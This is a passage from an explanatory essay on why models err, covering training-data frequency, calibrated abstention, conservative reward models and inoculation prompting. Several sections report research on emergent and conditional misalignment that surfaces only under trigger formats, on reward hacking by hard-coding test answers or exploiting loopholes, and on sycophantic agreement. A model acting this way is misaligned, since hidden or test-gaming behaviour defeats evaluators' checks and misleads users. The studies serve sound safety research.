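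The scientist questions in TrapQA show how easily a theory can be kept after its prediction fails. When fame did not explain the errors, Hu and colleagues attributed them to specific associations instead. They had not measured how common those associations were in training, so the experiment could not have shown the revised explanation to be wrong.

### Tracing errors to training data

A few developers publish their training data, so others can measure how common something is in it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a tool that searches all the data from every stage of an OLMo model's training and finds, within seconds, where passages of the model's answer appear word for word. A match can show where an answer may have come from, but testing a prior also requires counting how often the alternatives occur.

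According to Benford's law, an observation from 1881, about 30 percent of the numbers in many kinds of records begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew toward small digits in the 22.4-terabyte collection used to train OLMo 2. They then tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on seven kinds of arithmetic problem, written so that every digit appeared equally often in the answers.

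The models produced too many small digits, and the skew was even stronger in the first incorrect digit of Mistral-7B's wrong answers, which closely followed Benford's law. Random slips should have produced every digit about equally often, so this test can distinguish the view from a rival explanation. The researchers also had little room to choose a prior that suited their results, because Benford's law specifies the digit frequencies. When they disabled a small set of neurons that favoured particular digits, some wrong answers became right, which is evidence that the bias helped cause the errors.

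The main weakness is that OLMo's developers trained none of the six models, so OLMo's data are only a proxy for the real training data. This matters less for digits than it would for a riddle, because numbers are probably skewed in a similar way in most large collections of web text. The result supports the claim that the errors are predictable, but not that they come from correct weighing, because an arithmetic problem, like a cipher, has only one answer that fits.

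Other results show that frequency has some influence but leaves much unexplained. According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), models that judge whether one statement follows from another are right more often when word frequencies point to the correct answer than when they do not. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used the actual training data of OLMo and GPT-J, another open model, and found that how often two terms occurred together was closely related to how the models represented the facts connecting them. This properly measures the prior, but the study examined representations rather than errors.

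In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested whether word frequency causes factual errors. They examined cases in which models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave a wrong answer while the right one was detectable in their internal activity. Common words can start with an advantage when a model chooses its next token. But when they removed the part of the internal signal linked to word frequency, the models' choices shifted and the right answer rarely became the top choice. Strengthening the signal for the right answer restored its first token in most failures for most of the models, though most of the full answers were still wrong. The advantage of common words is therefore not enough to explain these errors. However, they estimated word frequency from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it is a cruder measure than the frequency of a fact.

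*HALoGEN* (2025) looked for the source of meetings that models invented between historical figures. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models, including OLMo, and checked whether the two people's names appeared together in any document of a pretraining collection. They rarely did, so the models had usually not learned a false association between the two people from text that mentioned both.

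A defender could reply that the model was making a blind guess, because people who ask about a meeting usually ask about one that took place. That may well be right, but the explanation came after the result, and if the names had often occurred together, the same defender could have called that association the cause. Testing the explanation would require counting how often documents of this kind describe a meeting and how often they deny one, then predicting how often the model will invent one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a more testable account, because anyone with the training data can calculate a minimum error rate in advance from the share of facts that appear only once.

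### Training on known frequencies

Researchers don't have to guess what is in the training data if they write it themselves. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50 percent.

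Measuring this share takes some care. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and the model gives the correct one 50 percent and each wrong one 5 percent. The correct solution then beats any single wrong one by ten to one, although the model has no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated. For the models with 86 million parameters, the results were:

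| Wrong solutions in training | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| A random error in each problem | 59.0% |
| The same false rule in every problem of a type | 48.8% |
| The same false rule, counting only solutions of equal length | 49.3% |
| Prediction from frequency alone | 50% |

Frequency predicts the results for the consistent false rule almost exactly. It fails for random errors, where the model favoured the correct solution although both versions were equally common. Correct solutions follow rules that apply to many problems, while each random error has to be memorised separately, so a natural explanation is that the model prefers what is easier to learn. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm a version of this explanation, in which models prefer whatever takes less information to describe, but neither confirmed it. He also has no explanation for why the model favoured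 the correct solution, with a share of 55.6 percent, over a different false rule that changed only the first multiplication.

One experiment, using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, changed only how the wrong solutions in the training data were chosen. When they were chosen at random, the correct solution's share was about 55 percent. When the choice followed a pattern that the model could learn, the share was about 43 percent. The proportions of right and wrong solutions were the same in both cases, so predicting errors from training data requires considering the structure of the data as well as the counts.

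### Results that would count against the view

Each of the three claims could fail in its own way.

- Predictability would fail if the wrong answers a model gives were no more common in its training data than other wrong answers of the same type, or if changing the proportions in the data and retraining left the errors as they were. It would also fail for errors that differ as much between two copies with different random seeds as between models trained on different data.
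- Fit to training would fail if the response also did badly on inputs held back from the training data. For an open model, researchers could search the data for close matches to a question it gets wrong. If those documents mostly give the right answer, the model's response does not fit its training.
- Correct weighing would fail if evidence of known strength moved the model's probabilities by the wrong amount, or if the same evidence had a different effect in a different layout. Li and colleagues have already found this for coin flips in several open models. Large changes in stated probabilities between attempts at the same prompt would count against the claim too.

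One experiment with the surgeon riddle could test several of these at once. Researchers would train copies of an open model on data with different shares of altered tellings, in which a certain wording favours the altered version by 50 to 1. The predictions can be written down before training starts:

| Altered tellings in training | Altered reading, if the model weighs the wording correctly | Altered reading, if it follows frequency and ignores the wording |
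|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 34% | 1% |
| 5% | 72% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% |

One test is to vary the proportion of altered tellings in the training data. A model that weighs the wording correctly should start to prefer the altered reading when altered tellings make up about 2 percent of the total, but one that ignores the wording should not do so until they make up half. If noise causes the errors, their rate should depend little on the proportion. Kang and colleagues came close to this test. They changed the answers paired with unfamiliar exam questions, and the model's guesses changed to match, but those questions gave the model almost no evidence to weigh.

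## What does the view imply for preventing failures?

If a failure is a sensible inference from misleading data, developers can prevent it by changing something the inference depends on. They can change the prior (the answer a model falls back on when it has little evidence), what the training examples are evidence of, or the evidence in the prompt.

### Rebalancing the training data

The most direct way to change a prior is to change how common things are in the training data. How large a change is needed depends on how well the model weighs evidence. With the invented figures for the surgeon riddle, a model that weighs the wording correctly would need about 2,000 altered tellings instead of 100, while a model that ignores the wording would need about 100,000.

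The usual way to keep a model from relying on spurious features is group-balanced training. Developers group the examples by label and spurious feature, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and give each group equal influence. In the earlier example, the background indicated the right animal in 95 percent of photographs and the shape in 90 percent, so the best guess followed the background. In balanced data the background is right only half the time, so the best guess follows the shape. But if the photographs in use still have the usual backgrounds, balancing lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. Balancing improves accuracy only if backgrounds match the animal less than 90 percent of the time in use.

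Developers can balance the groups by repeating examples from the small ones or discarding examples from the large ones. Repeating examples evens out the counts, which removes the statistical skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described. But the copies add no new hard cases, so the geometric skew remains, and training still pushes the model to use the background to help with the hardest photographs. Discarding examples reduces both skews but wastes data.

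Retraining only the network's last layer takes less compute. That layer combines the features that earlier layers have detected into an answer, so developers can keep those features and retrain it on a small balanced dataset. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using benchmarks including Waterbirds, which consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds appear on their usual background. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from about 75 to 93 percent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from about 98 to 94 percent.

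A new last layer works only if the network has already learned to detect the bird. It would not help the CoinRun agent that probably did not represent the coin at all. Both methods also require developers to know the spurious feature in advance, and usually to label it.

### When good data only hides the problem

Adding good examples can make a failure harder to find without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and the insecure code that had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, either plainly or with an instruction to put the answer in a Python template. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

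| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | With the Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Bayes' rule suggests why the share of insecure code mattered so little for GPT-4o. Suppose code formatting appears in half of the insecure examples and in one of every thousand helpful conversations. When the formatting is present, the odds are 125 to 1 in favour of the insecure context if insecure code makes up 20 percent of the data, and 4,500 to 1 if it makes up 90 percent. The model can be more than 99 percent sure of the context in both cases, so the helpful conversations change its behaviour only when the formatting is absent.

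The calculation does not explain every result. On some questions, including one in which the user offered to grant the model a wish, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code increased.

Making the good examples resemble the bad ones did not solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. None of the harmless recipes contained fish, so the data contained no examples of good behavior when fish came up.

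Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time with the template. That was still about ten times the rate without the template, and a developer who tested only plain questions would probably have missed the difference.

### Making caution the default

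Some inputs will remain unfamiliar no matter how varied the training data is. On these inputs, networks tend to revert to the best constant prediction, so developers can choose a training objective that makes this prediction cautious.

In the image experiment by Kang and colleagues with rewards of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of

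p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

so answering is worthwhile only when p is above 80 percent. On four image datasets, networks that predicted these rewards did about as well as ordinary classifiers on familiar images, and increasingly better as the images became stranger. The researchers also built a near-ideal competitor, a classifier whose probabilities they had corrected using the shifted images and which abstained below the best threshold. The reward-predicting networks had no such help, yet the gap between them and this competitor was small compared with their lead over the ordinary classifiers.

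The fallback is cautious only if a blind guess scores worse on average than the cautious answer. If 90 percent of the training images show dogs, always answering "dog" earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, so a network that reverts to the best constant answer will call every strange image a dog. Developers therefore have to check the class balance as well as the penalties. The method also does not protect against inputs that produce a strong but misleading signal, such as adversarial images.

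Long texts are harder because a single text, such as a biography, can mix true and false claims. In 2024, Kang and colleagues addressed this by training Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every claim during training would have been too slow, so a second model, the reward model, estimated the score. But a reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar claims, and if it rates an invented fact as true, training encourages more inventions.

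The fix was to control how the reward model scores unfamiliar claims. A standard reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that Llama 2 couldn't verify, so it learned that unfamiliar claims should often get high scores. The "conservative" version learned from texts that Llama 2 had written itself. Unfamiliar claims in those texts were mostly made up, so it learned to give them low scores.

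| Share of true claims | Ordinary finetuning | With the standard reward model | With the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots of films and books | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The improvement came from making fewer false claims, while the number of true ones stayed about the same or rose. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a small yellow dog and his owner, but the one trained with the conservative reward model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets. The same automatic fact-checker labelled the reward models' training data and measured the results, so some of the gain may reflect the checker's biases. Even so, the experiment applied the inference view successfully, because the researchers worked out which data would produce a harmless default and then obtained that default.

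### Telling the model how sure to be

No single default suits everyone, since someone playing a quiz wants a guess and a pharmacist checking a dose does not. Kalai and colleagues propose that each evaluation question state the confidence required to answer. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

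They want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks, so that a model no longer ranks lower for declining to answer when it is uncertain. GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it declined so often, but it slightly overtook o4-mini once the researchers told it to guess.

The proposal works only if models can follow the rule, and the evidence on this is discouraging. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties would have scored better by never answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 100 percent, a compliant model should almost always abstain, but with seven of the 20 wordings tested on one model, it abstained at most 80 percent of the time.

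A model can also abstain often without following the rule. If it declines 40 of every 100 questions whether the threshold is 50 or 90 percent, it is cautious but is not using the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) separates two possible reasons for this. In one of its tests, the prompt gives the model a candidate answer, the probability that the answer is correct and the scoring rule, then asks whether to answer or abstain. A wrong choice in this test cannot be due to a poor estimate of the model's own confidence.

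Training on varying thresholds has not reliably solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty. The resulting model hallucinated at about the same rate at every threshold. One possible reason is that the penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent but 99 points at 99 percent, so mistakes at the highest thresholds can dominate training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this with a rule that, for a threshold t, adds 1 − t points for a right answer and subtracts t for a wrong one. This gives the same threshold, but the penalty never exceeds 1 point. The paper notes that such a rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

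Developers can also let a program outside the model decide whether to keep its answer. *I-CALM* (2026) compares this method with others. The program averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer and discards the answer if the average is too low. The model then does not have to follow any rule, but its probabilities must still be informative. Reinforcement learning made GPT-4's probabilities less informative.

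The AA-Omniscience results for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that training can at least produce a general habit of declining to answer. Adjusting that habit to a stated threshold is harder.

### Changing what an example is evidence of

Developers sometimes cannot replace bad training examples because the same examples teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the prompts during finetuning. Developers remove the instruction after training, and the model then shows the trait less often than if it had been finetuned without the instruction.

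The persona calculation suggests a reason. On the earlier figures, a malicious programmer was 500 times as likely as an honest one to write a security hole unasked, so each example was strong evidence of malice. If the prompt requests the hole, the malicious programmer might write it 90 percent of the time and the honest one 80 percent, which lowers the ratio to 1.125. But 100 independent examples would still multiply the odds of malice by about 130,000. On this account, for such an instruction to work, it must explain the behaviour almost completely, or the examples must count for much less than independent evidence would.

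In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary finetuning, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, cheating, or unusual tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

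The meaning of the instruction mattered. A prompt that described the flaw in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention it failed. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Tan and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in all contexts.

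Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. One problem was a shortcut like the one described earlier. In the training data, only restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance had high ratings, and a model that learned this shortcut did badly on reviews with the opposite pattern. Adding a statement to the training prompts that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy when the best wording was used. Similar statements about food or shoe size were much less effective.

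In another experiment, a Qwen 2 model learned from programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example hard-coded the answer. It presumably learned format and syntax from the examples without learning to cheat by default.

If the prompt works by making the behaviour unsurprising, prompts that produce more of the behaviour before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four cases, with values from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the Qwen 2 model never cheated when told to, yet the instructions still inoculated it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts often fail to produce the trait they target, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. How often a prompt produces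 the behaviour before training is therefore a useful guide to choosing one, but making the behaviour unsurprising cannot be the only way that prompts inoculate.

Later work has extended the method to reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt, but almost never did so once the researchers removed the instruction that mentioned it. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from around 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Two of these models had already undergone pretraining intended to improve their behavior, and the two methods did not interfere with each other.

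### What an inoculated model still learns

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait when a prompt brings it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on the harmless biographical details that match Hitler, mixed with ordinary examples, and inoculated them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while uninoculated ones did so 31 percent of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. A similar instruction, to be funny when roleplaying, brought the persona back in up to 90 percent of answers in some copies and none in others. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, sometimes brought it back.

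The same work qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code caused almost no broader misbehaviour when users in the training data had asked for it for a class. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with GPT-4.1 on plain questions, but 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned when they framed the questions as material for a class. GPT-4o showed little of this effect. A legitimate reason in the training prompts therefore did not always stop the model from learning something bad from the code. In GPT-4.1, it partly restricted the bad behaviour to prompts like those in training.

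Models seem to respond to the form of the inoculation prompt as much as to its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the bad examples and found that prompts that negated the warning often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring a trait back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and that similarity of wording predicts the effect less well.

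In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace this leakage to a gap in the data. If every training example carries the same prompt, the data don't show whether the trait should appear with only that prompt, with any similar prompt or with prompts in general. Every example fits all three hypotheses equally well, which is the same problem as in CoinRun. The wanted trait also becomes weaker, because the data never show that it should appear without the prompt.

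They solve this by adding examples that separate the hypotheses. They pair a small set of responses that show only the wanted trait with varied prompts, including ordinary ones and ones that contradict the inoculation prompt. This set made up 5 percent of the data, which repetition raised to 25 percent. Across five pairs of traits, leakage fell to about the level of a model trained only on safe examples, and the models kept more of the wanted trait.

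Developers do not have to sort the examples perfectly. Leakage increased when bad examples ended up in the safe set, but giving safe examples the inoculation prompt did little harm. Developers should therefore inoculate any example they are unsure about. The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the unwanted trait, so they may also have to block that prompt when the model is in use. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights that produce the trait during training, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues note that it reports less leakage than ordinary inoculation.

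Studies can also overstate how much inoculation achieves. Any fixed prompt used in training but absent in testing may weaken whatever the model learned alongside it. The post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that this accounts for part of the measured effect, though how much seems to depend on the experiment. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt from one training example to the next sometimes restored wanted traits, but often made the method much worse at suppressing unwanted ones. Tan and colleagues' comparisons with irrelevant prompts suggest that the meaning of the instruction also matters.

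Suppressing a bad habit also does not teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that agree with users' false answers to maths problems. Inoculated models rarely rejected the false answer and gave the right one. If the training data contain no corrections, removing the evidence for sycophancy leaves the model with no evidence for correcting the user. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

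### Adding evidence when the model is in use

Users cannot change a model's training, but they can give the model more evidence, and how much it needs depends on the prior. Suppose the prior favours the usual reading of a question by 200 to 1. If each example in the prompt favours the unusual reading by 3 to 1, five examples are needed to make that reading more likely, since 3^5 = 243. A single plain statement that favours the unusual reading by 1,000 to 1 does more than all five examples.

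A few examples may therefore not be enough. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* gave GPT-2 XL various combinations of four film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model's average probability for "positive" stayed above 50 percent unless all four reviews were negative. Newer models are better at learning from examples, but several open models still gave too little weight to coin flips listed in the prompt.

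When the missing evidence is a fact, a system can use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. Models made very few errors on the scientist questions in TrapQA when the prompt included both profiles, but the researchers had supplied the right ones. A real search may return a page about someone else with the same name, and the model may rely on that person's date of birth for the same reason that it relies on a made-up date that it has just generated.

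For altered riddles and impossible requests, the most useful evidence to give a model is a direct statement of what is unusual. In tests by Wu and colleagues, such a statement fixed most of the failures in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. But the user has to know which detail the model will mishandle, and someone who knows to write "remember that the car has to be there" probably doesn't need advice about the car wash. A general instruction to look for hidden problems doesn't require the user to know this, but it can make a model find problems that don't exist.

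Models also follow the prior, or carry on with an earlier plan, when a correction is present but far from the decision or surrounded by other text. Longer prompts removed most of the benefit of the reasoning framework on the car-wash question, and the reminder to Claude Mythos 5 about the scope of its task lost much of its effect within three turns. A correct reasoner would not need the reminder to be in a particular place. Developers should put important corrections just before the decisions they should affect, and repeat them during long tasks.

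### Errors that need other remedies

These methods work by changing the data or the evidence, so they are less useful for errors with other causes. When inductive bias decides between two goals that fit the training data equally well, developers can add examples that distinguish the goals, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels. But they first have to notice the ambiguity, and sometimes the bias is strong enough that they have to change the training objective.

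*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) studied finetuning on narrowly harmful data, which tends to make a model misaligned in general, although the model could in principle learn to misbehave only on the narrow task. General misalignment achieved a lower loss and was more robust to small changes to the model. The researchers obtained narrow misalignment only after adding a penalty for predictions that differed from the original model's. The same examples thus led to different behaviour depending on the training objective, and rebalancing them might not have helped.

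Overcoming a limit in the architecture requires changing the architecture or giving the model a tool to compensate. A network that cannot produce numbers above a fixed size will not learn to do so from more examples, and a model that cannot run a simulation needs a way to execute code. If errors vary between attempts, averaging several answers can remove much of the variation. But averaging won't correct a bad prior, because a model that misreads a riddle the same way every time will still misread it after 300 attempts.

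Developers therefore have to find out why a model fails before choosing a remedy. They can repeat the question to see how much the answer varies, retrain with different random seeds to see how much depends on chance, and add a plain statement of the missing fact to see whether the model can use it. These tests take little compute for a single prompt but much more when they involve retraining a large model.

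A reasonable error can also do as much harm as an unreasonable one. The harm may even be harder to prevent, because a model that follows its training data correctly can pass every test drawn from the same data. The network that relied on surgeons' ink marks may have made the best possible use of its training images, but a patient whose skin cancer no doctor has marked yet could still go home undiagnosed. The people who chose the images are the ones who could have prevented that.
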